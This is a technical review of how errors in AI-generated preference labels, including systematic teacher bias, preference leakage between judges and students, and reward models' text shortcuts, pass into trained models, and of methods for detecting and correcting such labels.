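Systematic errors are not always worse than random ones. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) used vision-language models as teachers for simulated control tasks. For each pair of images, the teacher chose the one that showed better progress, such as a pole standing more upright on a moving cart. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train an agent. For comparison, they trained other agents with random errors at the teacher's error rate.

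The teachers were three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. Higher returns are better, and on the pole task the best possible values are close to zero.

| Task and teacher | Teacher's error rate | Agent's return with the teacher's labels | Agent's return with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, 7B | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| Pole, 32B | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| Pole, 72B | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Football, 7B | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
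| Football, 32B | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Football, 72B | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest teacher was wrong on nearly half of the pole pairs, but the agent trained on its labels did far better than the one trained with random errors. Most of the teacher's mistakes were on images that looked almost the same, where choosing the wrong position does little harm. Its labels for clearly different positions were mostly right, whereas random errors are as common on those pairs as on similar ones.

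The other results are harder to interpret. On the pole task, agents trained by the two larger teachers did worse than agents trained on labels with random errors at the same low rates. None of the teachers could train an agent to solve the football task, in which a robot arm has to push a ball into a goal. Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once, so much of the variation may be chance.

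They also simulated systematic errors in three walking and running tasks, using a training method that tries to detect wrong labels, and averaged the results over five runs. When 40 per cent of the labels were wrong on the walking task, the average return was 360 if the errors were in labels for similar movements and 120 if they were random, though both figures varied a lot between runs. On the running task, errors in labels for similar movements that the reward model was also unsure about reduced the return from 309 to almost zero.

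For written answers, this suggests that a teacher's consistent mistakes matter less on close comparisons than on clear ones. A wrong label does little harm if two descriptions of the bicycle chart are equally accurate and differ slightly in tone, but it does much more if the teacher repeatedly chooses polished prose over the correct number. However, these experiments trained agents to move, and such agents may respond to errors differently from models that write or score text.

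### A weak teacher's labels on new kinds of preferences

A student may learn its teacher's systematic errors without losing accuracy on the kind of data it trained on. The damage might appear only when the questions, the answer style or the annotators' standards change. Le and colleagues tested this with text-only reward models on six preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, they trained a small teacher on half of the original labels and had it relabel the other half. They then trained a larger student on the teacher's labels and, for comparison, an identical model on the original labels. They tested every model on its own dataset and on the other two in the same category.

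The table shows one of these sets of results, with Llama 3.2 1B as the teacher and Llama 3.1 8B as the student. Both were trained on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | Anthropic's helpfulness data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.0% | 63.9% | 53.0% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 75.7% | 68.7% | 54.4% |
| Student trained on the original labels | 79.3% | 73.5% | 61.0% |

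The student beat its teacher on all three tests but was barely better than chance on Anthropic's data. Testing on HelpSteer3 alone would have made the project look like a success. Training on the teacher's labels lowered the student's score by 3.6 points on HelpSteer3 and 6.6 points on Anthropic's data, which fits the idea that some inherited errors do more harm when the data changes.

But the original labels didn't transfer well to Anthropic's data either. A model of the same size trained on Anthropic's own labels reached 72.6 per cent, nearly 12 points more than the student trained on HelpSteer3's original labels. Most of the student's shortfall there would therefore remain even if the teacher had made no mistakes.

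The averages across all the datasets and two model families show the same pattern. On unfamiliar data, students trained on the teachers' labels scored 6.37 points below models trained on that data's own labels. Students trained on the original labels still scored 5.22 points below those models, so the teachers' labels accounted for the other 1.15 points. On familiar data, the teachers' labels lowered the students' scores by 1.01 points. On average, then, the teachers' errors did barely more harm on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, although the harm did increase in the HelpSteer3 example.

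The study did not separate random errors from systematic ones. It also changed several things at once, since the datasets differ in their questions, answer styles and labelling rules. For example, preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's helpfulness data. A student that has learned to judge long answers may have little basis for judging short ones.

Some of the harm from weak labels may come from how far training moves the student from its starting point. Le and colleagues added a penalty for changes in the student's internal representations of the answers. The penalty reduced the harm from the teachers' labels on unfamiliar data from 1.15 to 0.23 points, and training took about 14 per cent longer in one measured run.

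### Judges that favour their own students

If a student has learned its teacher's preferences, the teacher should rate that student more highly than other judges do. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with text-only models. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students' answers to the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 questions.

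The researchers measured the bias for two judges at a time. Let W(A, a) be the win rate that judge A gives its own student a, and let M(a) be the average of the win rates that both judges give that student. With the same notation for judge B and its student b, the preference leakage score is

½ × [(W(A, a) − M(a)) / M(a) + (W(B, b) − M(b)) / M(b)]

Suppose each judge gives its own student 60 per cent of the wins and the other judge's student 40 per cent. Then M is 50 per cent for both students, and the score is 20 per cent. A score of zero means that the two judges agree about the students on average, but they could still share a bias.

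For the Mistral students, the score was 23.6 per cent for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, 16.4 per cent for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1 per cent for GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students gave similar results. If the two students are evenly matched, a score of 23.6 per cent means that each judge gives its own student about 62 per cent of the wins.

These students had copied whole answers. To test preference labels, Li and colleagues first trained Mistral on answers written by people. They then had GPT-4o and Gemini each label pairs of answers, and trained a copy of the student on each judge's labels with DPO. The score fell to 5.2 per cent (7.7 on Arena-Hard and 2.7 on AlpacaEval), meaning that a judge gave its own student about 53 per cent of the wins. When the researchers only showed the student four example answers in the prompt, without training it on the judges' data, the score was −2.7 per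 cent, so the 5.2 may be partly chance. If the effect is real, a teacher's preferences pass to the student much more weakly through labels than through copied answers.

Much of the effect seems to come from surface features. In a follow-up with a newer Gemini judge, another model rewrote the students' answers in a different style with the same meaning, and the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. Removing distinctive formatting instead reduced it to 9.8 per cent. The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and larger on programming and writing.

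Using the teacher to judge the test can also hide the teacher's errors. Suppose the teacher that favours length labels a new set of 1,000 pairs like those in the opening example. A student that always chooses the longer answer will match 880 of its labels, while a student that gets every pair right will match only 840. The developer would choose the first student, even though its true accuracy is 80 per cent and the second student's is 100 per cent.

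A judge from another company is safer, but its tendencies also need to differ. In the tests with copied answers, judges from related models also favoured one another's students. The score for this favouritism was 8.9 per cent when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, compared with 2.8 per cent when the judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

### Students that don't need the image

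A multimodal student can also fit the labels without using the image if the text of the answers is enough to predict them. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, measured how often this happens. They trained reward models based on InternVL2 8B, with and without the images, on three datasets: VLFeedback, which has labels from GPT-4V; POVID, which creates rejected answers by inserting errors into standard ones; and RLHF-V. The table shows accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset.

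| Training and test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images in both | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Images in training only | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| No images | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

Models that had never seen an image were on average only 1.2 points less accurate. A high score on data like the training set is therefore very weak evidence that a student checks answers against images.

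The clues in the text were mostly specific to each dataset. When each model trained with images was tested on the other two datasets, average accuracy fell from 91.4 to 68.1 per cent. The model trained on POVID fell from a perfect score to 47.8 per cent on one of them, slightly worse than guessing.

Li and colleagues then used the text-only models to split the unfamiliar pairs into those that could be ranked correctly from the text clues and those that could not. The models trained with images were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs where the text clues failed. Some of those pairs may simply be harder, but such a large gap suggests the models relied heavily on the text.

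Length explained only a small part of the text-only models' accuracy. The preferred answer is longer in 60 per cent of VLFeedback's pairs, 68 per cent of RLHF-V's and 32 per cent of POVID's. When the researchers balanced the test pairs by length, the text-only models were slightly less accurate but still did well. In POVID, the inserted errors often brought in details that the question had not asked about. Even if every label is correct, the student could learn to reject answers because they contain irrelevant details, not because they don't match the picture.

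A reward model that has learned a poor shortcut can also make the answers users see worse than they would be with no reward model. The researchers had InternVL2 8B write 64 answers to each question and used the reward models to choose one. Without selection, its score on MM-Vet was 43.4. Choosing with the reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered the score to 39.9, while choosing with the one trained on VLFeedback raised it to 49.0.

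To reduce the reliance on text, Li and colleagues trained a text-only model alongside the main one and gave each pair the weight

w = L_text / (L_text + L)

where L_text is the text-only model's loss on the pair and L is the main model's. Pairs that the text-only model finds hard get more weight. Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1 to 78.5 per cent, and accuracy on familiar ones fell only from 91.4 to 90.2. The improvement supports the view that text shortcuts caused much of the original drop.

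The formula may also reduce the effect of some of a teacher's systematic errors. Suppose the main model reads the bicycle chart correctly and prefers "March, 50", while the text-only model prefers the fuller answer for its prose. If the teacher wrongly chooses the fuller answer, the text-only model's loss might be 0.31 and the main model's 1.31, which gives the pair a weight of 0.19. With the right label, the losses swap and the weight is 0.81. This follows from the formula rather than from measurements, and it depends on the main model already reading the chart correctly. If both models have learned to prefer fuller answers, the wrong label gets about the same weight as any other.

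### What drawing both answers from one model can fix

Writing style is another shortcut in the text, so Zhang and colleagues draw both answers in most pairs from one model. They criticise MM-RLHF and also the training data of an earlier reward model, IXC-2.5-Reward, in which a single model wrote all the rejected answers to general questions and questions about text in images.

A trained classifier can easily recognise a model's style. In the *Preference Leakage* experiments, a small text classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4 per cent of the time, although the students differed only in which model's answers they had trained on. The large judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers when asked. So asking a capable model whether it can tell two styles apart is a poor way to check whether a reward model could learn the difference.

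When both answers come from one model, authorship is useless as a clue. This removes a shortcut that comes from how developers collect answers, but leaves the teacher's own biases in place. One model can write a short answer and a long one to the same question, and a teacher that favours length will still choose the long one too often. All 1,000 pairs in the opening example could come from a single model without changing any of the numbers.

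The benefit of taking both answers from one model is also hard to quantify. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of pipeline steps started with such pairs, so it doesn't show how a student would have done on pairs with answers from different sources. A simple check would be to train a text-only reward model on the finished pairs, as was done for VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V. If it predicts the labels almost as well as a model that is also given the images, the text still contains strong clues to the labels, whoever wrote the answers.

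### From a misread chart to a student's answers

None of these studies follows one known visual error from a multimodal teacher's labels into a student that answers questions about images. Text-only experiments have come closer for other traits, such as the animal preferences that Magistrali and colleagues passed to students through labels. The transfer of visual errors from teacher to student is an inference, and it is stronger for some errors than for others.

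Perceptual judgment bias, the failure to mark down answers that contradict the image, probably passes easily to the student when it appears as a preference for richer prose. The student can detect rich prose from the text alone, and the results for text-only reward models show that it readily learns such clues. Even a larger student with better vision might learn this preference, because the labels reward it.

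The effect of a misread image is harder to predict. If the teacher's errors in reading bars follow no pattern, they will partly cancel out across many charts. If the teacher always reads bars without number labels as slightly too tall, the student could learn to prefer answers with inflated numbers. But to learn that rule, the student would have to judge the bars' heights from the image, and a student that does this well may already read the values correctly. The preference labels would then conflict with what it had already learned.

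Researchers could use charts drawn by a program to test directly whether a systematic labelling error reaches the student. They could label the same pairs in three ways: correctly from the table of numbers, with every bar read one gridline too high, and with random errors at the same overall rate. They could then train a student on each set and ask it to read new charts. If only the student trained on the inflated readings consistently gave numbers that were too high, the error would have passed from the labels to the answers.

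## Finding and correcting wrong labels

A developer can change or drop wrong labels before training, or train with a loss that allows for errors. Both approaches work best on random errors. Removing systematic errors usually requires information the teacher didn't have, such as labels from people. The experiments with voting and entropy filters used images, and all the others used only text.

### Voting, flipping and relabelling

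Zhang and colleagues wanted to add five public datasets to the pairs they had built themselves, but they considered the public labels noisy. Having a leading commercial model relabel everything would have been too expensive. Their method uses reward models for most of the work and larger models only for disputed pairs:

1. Several reward models vote on each pair. The result is a preference strength, which is negative if they favour the answer marked as rejected. Of the pairs with negative strength, the most negative half have their labels flipped.
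2. The reward model trained on the initial data scores both answers. If it agrees with the label, the pair stays.
3. Several multimodal models compare the answers in each remaining pair twice, once in each order. The majority sets the label, and a tie removes the pair.

Suppose a public dataset marks the fuller answer about the bicycles as chosen, although its number is wrong. If the reward models score "March, 50" much higher, the first step flips the label. If they score it only slightly higher, the label stays until the second step, where the trained reward model may also rank "March, 50" higher. Three multimodal models would then cast six votes in total. Four votes for "March, 50" would correct the label, and a three-three split would remove the pair.

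Zhang and colleagues ran this process in two rounds. They cleaned RLAIF-V, POVID and VLFeedback first, trained a better reward model on the result, and used it to recheck all the training data, including their own pairs. They then did the same with MM-RLHF and WildVision-Battle, a collection of human preferences.

Flipping a fixed half of the labels that the reward models vote against is risky when a dataset is already good. Suppose only 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, but the reward models vote against 10 per cent. The first step then flips 5 per cent of the labels, so at least 4 per cent of the dataset goes from right to wrong. The later steps may reverse some of those flips, but only if their models disagree with the ones that voted.

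### What the cleaning gained

The table shows the reward model's accuracy, in per cent, at each stage.

| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial data | 470,000 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 84.7 | 79.4 |
| With uncleaned public data | 942,000 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 92.9 | 75.5 |
| After the first round | 869,000 | 82.1 | 79.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 |
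| After the second round | 929,000 | 83.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 | 80.5 |

Cleaning turned a loss of 3.9 points into a gain of 1.1. The cleaned dataset is only about 13,000 pairs smaller, so most of the improvement probably came from changing labels rather than dropping pairs. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many labels each step changed or whether people agreed with the changes.

The effect of cleaning differed by benchmark. On Multimodal RewardBench, the public data lowered the score, and cleaning only brought it back to its initial level. Nearly all of the final gain came from VL-RewardBench, where the model got about 55 more comparisons right. On MM-RLHF-RewardBench, the uncleaned data gave the best result, 92.9 per cent. The final result was 89.4 per cent, a difference of only six comparisons, so it may be chance. The process may also have overruled some correct human labels in the related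 MM-RLHF dataset.

### Dropping pairs that a model finds uncertain

A cheaper filter keeps the pairs on which a model gives a confident verdict. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Guided Data-Efficient Training for Multimodal Reasoning Reward Models*, measured confidence by the entropy of the word that states the verdict:

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the possible words and p is the probability of each. A model that gives one answer a 95 per cent chance and the other 5 per cent has an entropy of 0.20. An even split gives 0.69. On 80,000 labelled pairs, the model's verdicts matched the labels less often as entropy rose.

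The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter model that they had already fine-tuned to judge answers. Of 17,000 difficult pairs for reinforcement learning, they kept the 2,500 with the lowest entropy. On VL-RewardBench, the model scored 69.3 per cent before this stage, 71.4 after training on all the pairs and 71.1 after training on the selected ones. The score reached 77.2 only when they also sorted the selected pairs from low to high entropy in each pass. Selection alone therefore cut the data by 85 per cent without improving the overall result. It raised accuracy on reasoning from 68.8 to 84.5 per cent but lowered it on hallucination from 76.5 to 68.5.

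The filter removes ambiguous pairs, where random errors are probably common. It doesn't check whether the label matches the confident verdict, so a clear pair with a wrong label stays in the data. It also does little about systematic errors. If the model has learned to prefer polished prose, it may be most confident on the pairs where that preference makes its verdict wrong.

### A loss that allows for random flips

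Chowdhury and colleagues leave the labels alone and change the loss. Let L be the ordinary DPO loss for a pair as labelled, L_swap the loss with the label reversed, and e the share of labels that random errors have flipped. Their robust loss is

L_robust = ((1 − e) L − e L_swap) / (1 − 2e)

Take the bicycle pair again, with a student that correctly prefers the short answer by a difference of 1. The ordinary loss is 0.313 under the right label and 1.313 under the wrong one. With e at 0.15, the robust loss under the right label is

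(0.85 × 0.313 − 0.15 × 1.313) / 0.70 = 0.099

and under the wrong label it is 1.527. If 85 per cent of such pairs have the right label, the average is 0.85 × 0.099 + 0.15 × 1.527 = 0.313, exactly the loss from clean labels.

The robust loss adds e/(1 − 2e), or 0.21, to the strength of every update, including those from wrong labels, which it does not identify. The strength rises from 0.27 to 0.48 for a right label and from 0.73 to 0.95 for a wrong one. Because right labels are more common, the average push towards the short answer rises from 0.12 to 0.27, which is what clean labels would give.

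In the film-review experiment, the robust loss performed as well with 40 per cent of labels flipped as training on clean labels. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the robust loss with e set to 0.1 improved Llama 2 7B's win rate by 51.2 per cent over the starting model, compared with 45.8 per cent for ordinary DPO.

The correction assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong. The teacher that favours longer answers in the earlier example is wrong on 16 per cent of all pairs, but where the shorter answer is right, only 40 per cent of its labels are right. With e at 0.16, the robust loss treats that group as if only 35 per cent of its labels were right ((0.40 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.32)), so the student becomes more confident in the wrong answer than it would with ordinary DPO.

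The developer also has to know e, or try several values and compare the results. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) object in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* that a single estimated error rate may miss complicated patterns of noise. Their alternative, Dr. DPO, gives less weight to labels to which the student assigns a low probability. At its middle setting, the bicycle pair would count 2.7 times as much with the right label as with the wrong one, and at a stricter setting 7.4 times as much. This helps only if the student already ranks the pair correctly, which fits Dr. DPO's poor results with length-dependent errors in Cho and colleagues' test.

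### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

People can correct systematic errors, but they cannot check every label. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to decide which pairs people should see. The researchers trained the reward model on labels from GPT-4o, then sorted the pairs by the reward of the answer GPT-4o chose minus the reward of the one it rejected. A large positive gap strongly supports GPT-4o's label, and a negative gap means the reward model scored the rejected answer higher.

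The sorted gaps form a curve that bends sharply near each end. If the upper bend is at a gap of 2, the method trusts labels with gaps above 2 and automatically flips those with gaps below −2, where the reward model disagrees just as strongly. Human labelling starts at −2, among the pairs where GPT-4o's labels are least reliable. The next reward model trains on the human labels and the more trustworthy GPT-4o labels, and the process repeats. To control the mix, one setting leaves out pairs near the doubtful end, and a second repeats each human-labelled pair so that the far more numerous GPT-4o labels don't outweigh it.

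On Anthropic's preference data, human labels for 6 per cent of the pairs raised reward-model accuracy from 74.7 to 89.6 per cent. On a dataset of summaries, human labels for 7 per cent of the pairs raised it from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs improved accuracy only slightly.

The final reward model then relabelled the full dataset for DPO. On Anthropic's data, the resulting model beat its starting point in 58.1 per cent of comparisons, compared with 49.2 per cent for a model trained on GPT-4o's labels and 55.7 per cent for one trained on all the human labels. Xu and colleagues think their method did better than training on the full human set because it removed some noisy human labels.

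These gains may not be as large on other data. Le and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter reward model reached only 72.6 per cent on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs after training on that dataset's own labels, so the accuracy of nearly 90 per cent may reflect an easier or cleaner test. The method can also miss a systematic error that the reward model has learned well, because the pairs it affects have large positive gaps and people never see them.

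### Estimating the teacher's bias from a trusted sample

*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a small, trusted set of pairs with human labels, but uses it to correct the student's updates instead of individual labels. The teacher labels both this set and a much larger one. At each training step, the method calculates three average updates (gradients): g_H from the trusted pairs with human labels, g_T from the same pairs with the teacher's labels, and G_T from the large set with the teacher's labels.

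The difference g_H − g_T estimates how the teacher's errors distort training. Adding it to G_T removes the teacher's bias on average, but the estimate is noisy when the trusted set is small. ABC-Align therefore combines the three updates as

b G_T + a g_H + (1 − a − b) g_T

With a and b both at 1, this is the full correction. The remaining bias is always 1 − a times the teacher's bias, whatever the value of b, which affects only the noise. For a very large teacher-labelled set, the best value of a is

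a = B² / (B² + s²)

where B is the size of the teacher's bias and s² is the variance of the best fully corrected update. If B is 8 and s is 4, in the same units, a is 64/80, or 0.8, and the method removes four fifths of the bias. If B is only 2, a is 0.2, because a full correction would add more noise than it removed bias. The method adjusts both settings during training.

Most of the tests used teachers with random errors, but one used real reward models as teachers, whose disagreements with people clustered around features such as length and formatting. The researchers trained a scoring layer on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with human labels for 5 per cent of the pairs. The table shows its accuracy.

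| Teacher's agreement with people | Human labels only | Human and teacher labels pooled | Earlier method with no remaining bias | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align beat the next-best method by 3 to 7 points. In the last row, the teacher agreed with people no more often than chance, yet ABC-Align still scored 5 points higher than training on the human labels alone. This suggests that not all of the gain comes from the teacher's judgments. The extra prompts and answers may have helped, or the difference may be variation between runs.

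In a DPO test with 10 per cent random label flips and 5 per cent human labels, Frankel and colleagues report accuracy of 72 per cent for ABC-Align, 69 per cent for the earlier method and 67 per cent for pooling the labels.

The correction can only reflect errors that appear in the trusted set. If only 20 of 200 trusted pairs are about charts, those 20 give a poor estimate of how the teacher misreads charts. A developer who suspects a problem with charts should collect more trusted chart pairs and weight them so that charts still count in proportion to their share of the data.

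### When the filter shares the teacher's mistakes

A filter trained on the teacher's labels may learn the teacher's mistakes and approve them. Zhang and colleagues' first filter carries this risk because it is a reward model trained mostly on labels from GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 favours polished prose over correct numbers, the reward model may do the same. It would then approve public labels with that error and send some correct labels to be judged again.

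Xu and colleagues tested a similar loop by running their method without any human labels. After five rounds, accuracy had risen only from 75.0 to 75.7 per cent on Anthropic's data and from 74.7 to 75.2 per cent on the summaries. With human labels, it reached 87.7 and 83.7 per cent. The gain also depended on two settings, which left out doubtful pairs and repeated the human-labelled ones. With human labels but without these settings, the scores were 75.8 and 76.0 per cent.

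Zhang and colleagues' filter probably did better because it learned from GPT-5.2 but mostly checked labels from other sources. The public labels came from people, GPT-4V, open models and inserted errors, so the filter could catch mistakes that GPT-5.2 wouldn't make. In Xu and colleagues' loop without human labels, a model that had learned from GPT-4o had to find GPT-4o's errors. Zhang and colleagues also rechecked their GPT-5.2 labels, but did not measure how much that helped.

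Using a judge from another company doesn't completely solve the problem. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. In one task, Jev decided whether chatbot replies in HealthBench, a set of health conversations, met criteria that physicians had also judged. It made 92 errors, and three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek gave the same wrong verdict 55.8 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the expected figure would have been 27.5 per cent, based on how often each judge made the same mistake on comparable cases.

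The overlap was greater on Jev's most confident errors. In a sample of 12, the three judges repeated the wrong verdict 32 times out of 36, compared with 10 expected. The physicians had been unanimous on 11 of the 12, so disagreement among people can explain little of the overlap. On seven other sets of ratings, the judges repeated 96.0 per cent of Jev's most confident errors, and the companies' more expensive models repeated 94.8 per cent. Human raters had often disagreed on those cases, so some of the errors may be matters of opinion.

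Suppose 85 per cent of the teacher's labels are right and a second judge approves 85 per cent of the right ones. If the judge also approved 27.5 per cent of the wrong labels, 95 per cent of the approved labels would be right. If it approved 55.8 per cent of the wrong labels, 90 per cent of the approved labels would be right. The filter would still help in the second case, but errors would be about twice as common among the approved labels as in the first case, and most would be ones that both models tend to make.

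Adding more judges brings diminishing returns. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.206 between the errors of ten open-weight judges. With n judges and correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which is 3.5 for these ten, even when they all agree. With the same correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than about five independent ones. Differences in model family, prompt style and training seed did not remove the shared errors. Rao and Callison-Burch likewise found that combining three judges' verdicts was never significantly more accurate than using the best single judge.

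These results are a reason to check labels without relying on another model's opinion, for example by using the data behind a chart or having a careful person examine a photograph.

### Checks before accepting a labelled dataset

Someone who receives a dataset with teacher labels could carry out these checks in order, starting with the cheapest:

1. Ask for each pair's history, including the models that wrote the answers, the teacher, the reference and its source, the scores from each round, and any label that a filter changed. Mark human labels so that no later filter overwrites them unnoticed.
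2. Look for errors that a program can find. The same pair may appear twice with opposite labels, or a chosen answer may contradict the data behind a chart. Remove any overlap with the benchmarks.
3. Have the teacher judge a few hundred pairs again with the answers in the opposite order. Group the changed verdicts by type of question to see where the teacher is unreliable.
4. Count how often the longer answer wins, then train a text-only reward model to see how well it can predict the labels without the images.
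5. Have people audit a random sample from each type of question, and a separate sample of the labels that a filter flipped. If they reject more than half of the flips, restoring the original labels would make the dataset more accurate.
6. Test the filter on pairs with known answers. Swap some labels at random and others in favour of a suspected bias, such as length, then count how many of each the filter catches. If it finds only the random swaps, don't rely on it to remove that bias.
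7. Decide what to do with each type of question separately. If the errors look random and fairly rare, keep the labels and consider the robust loss. If they follow a pattern, obtain better references or human labels for those pairs. Leave out any group whose labels are no better than chance until someone has relabelled it.
8. Train a small student with and without the new data. Compare the two by type of question, using human-labelled pairs that neither the students nor the filter have seen.
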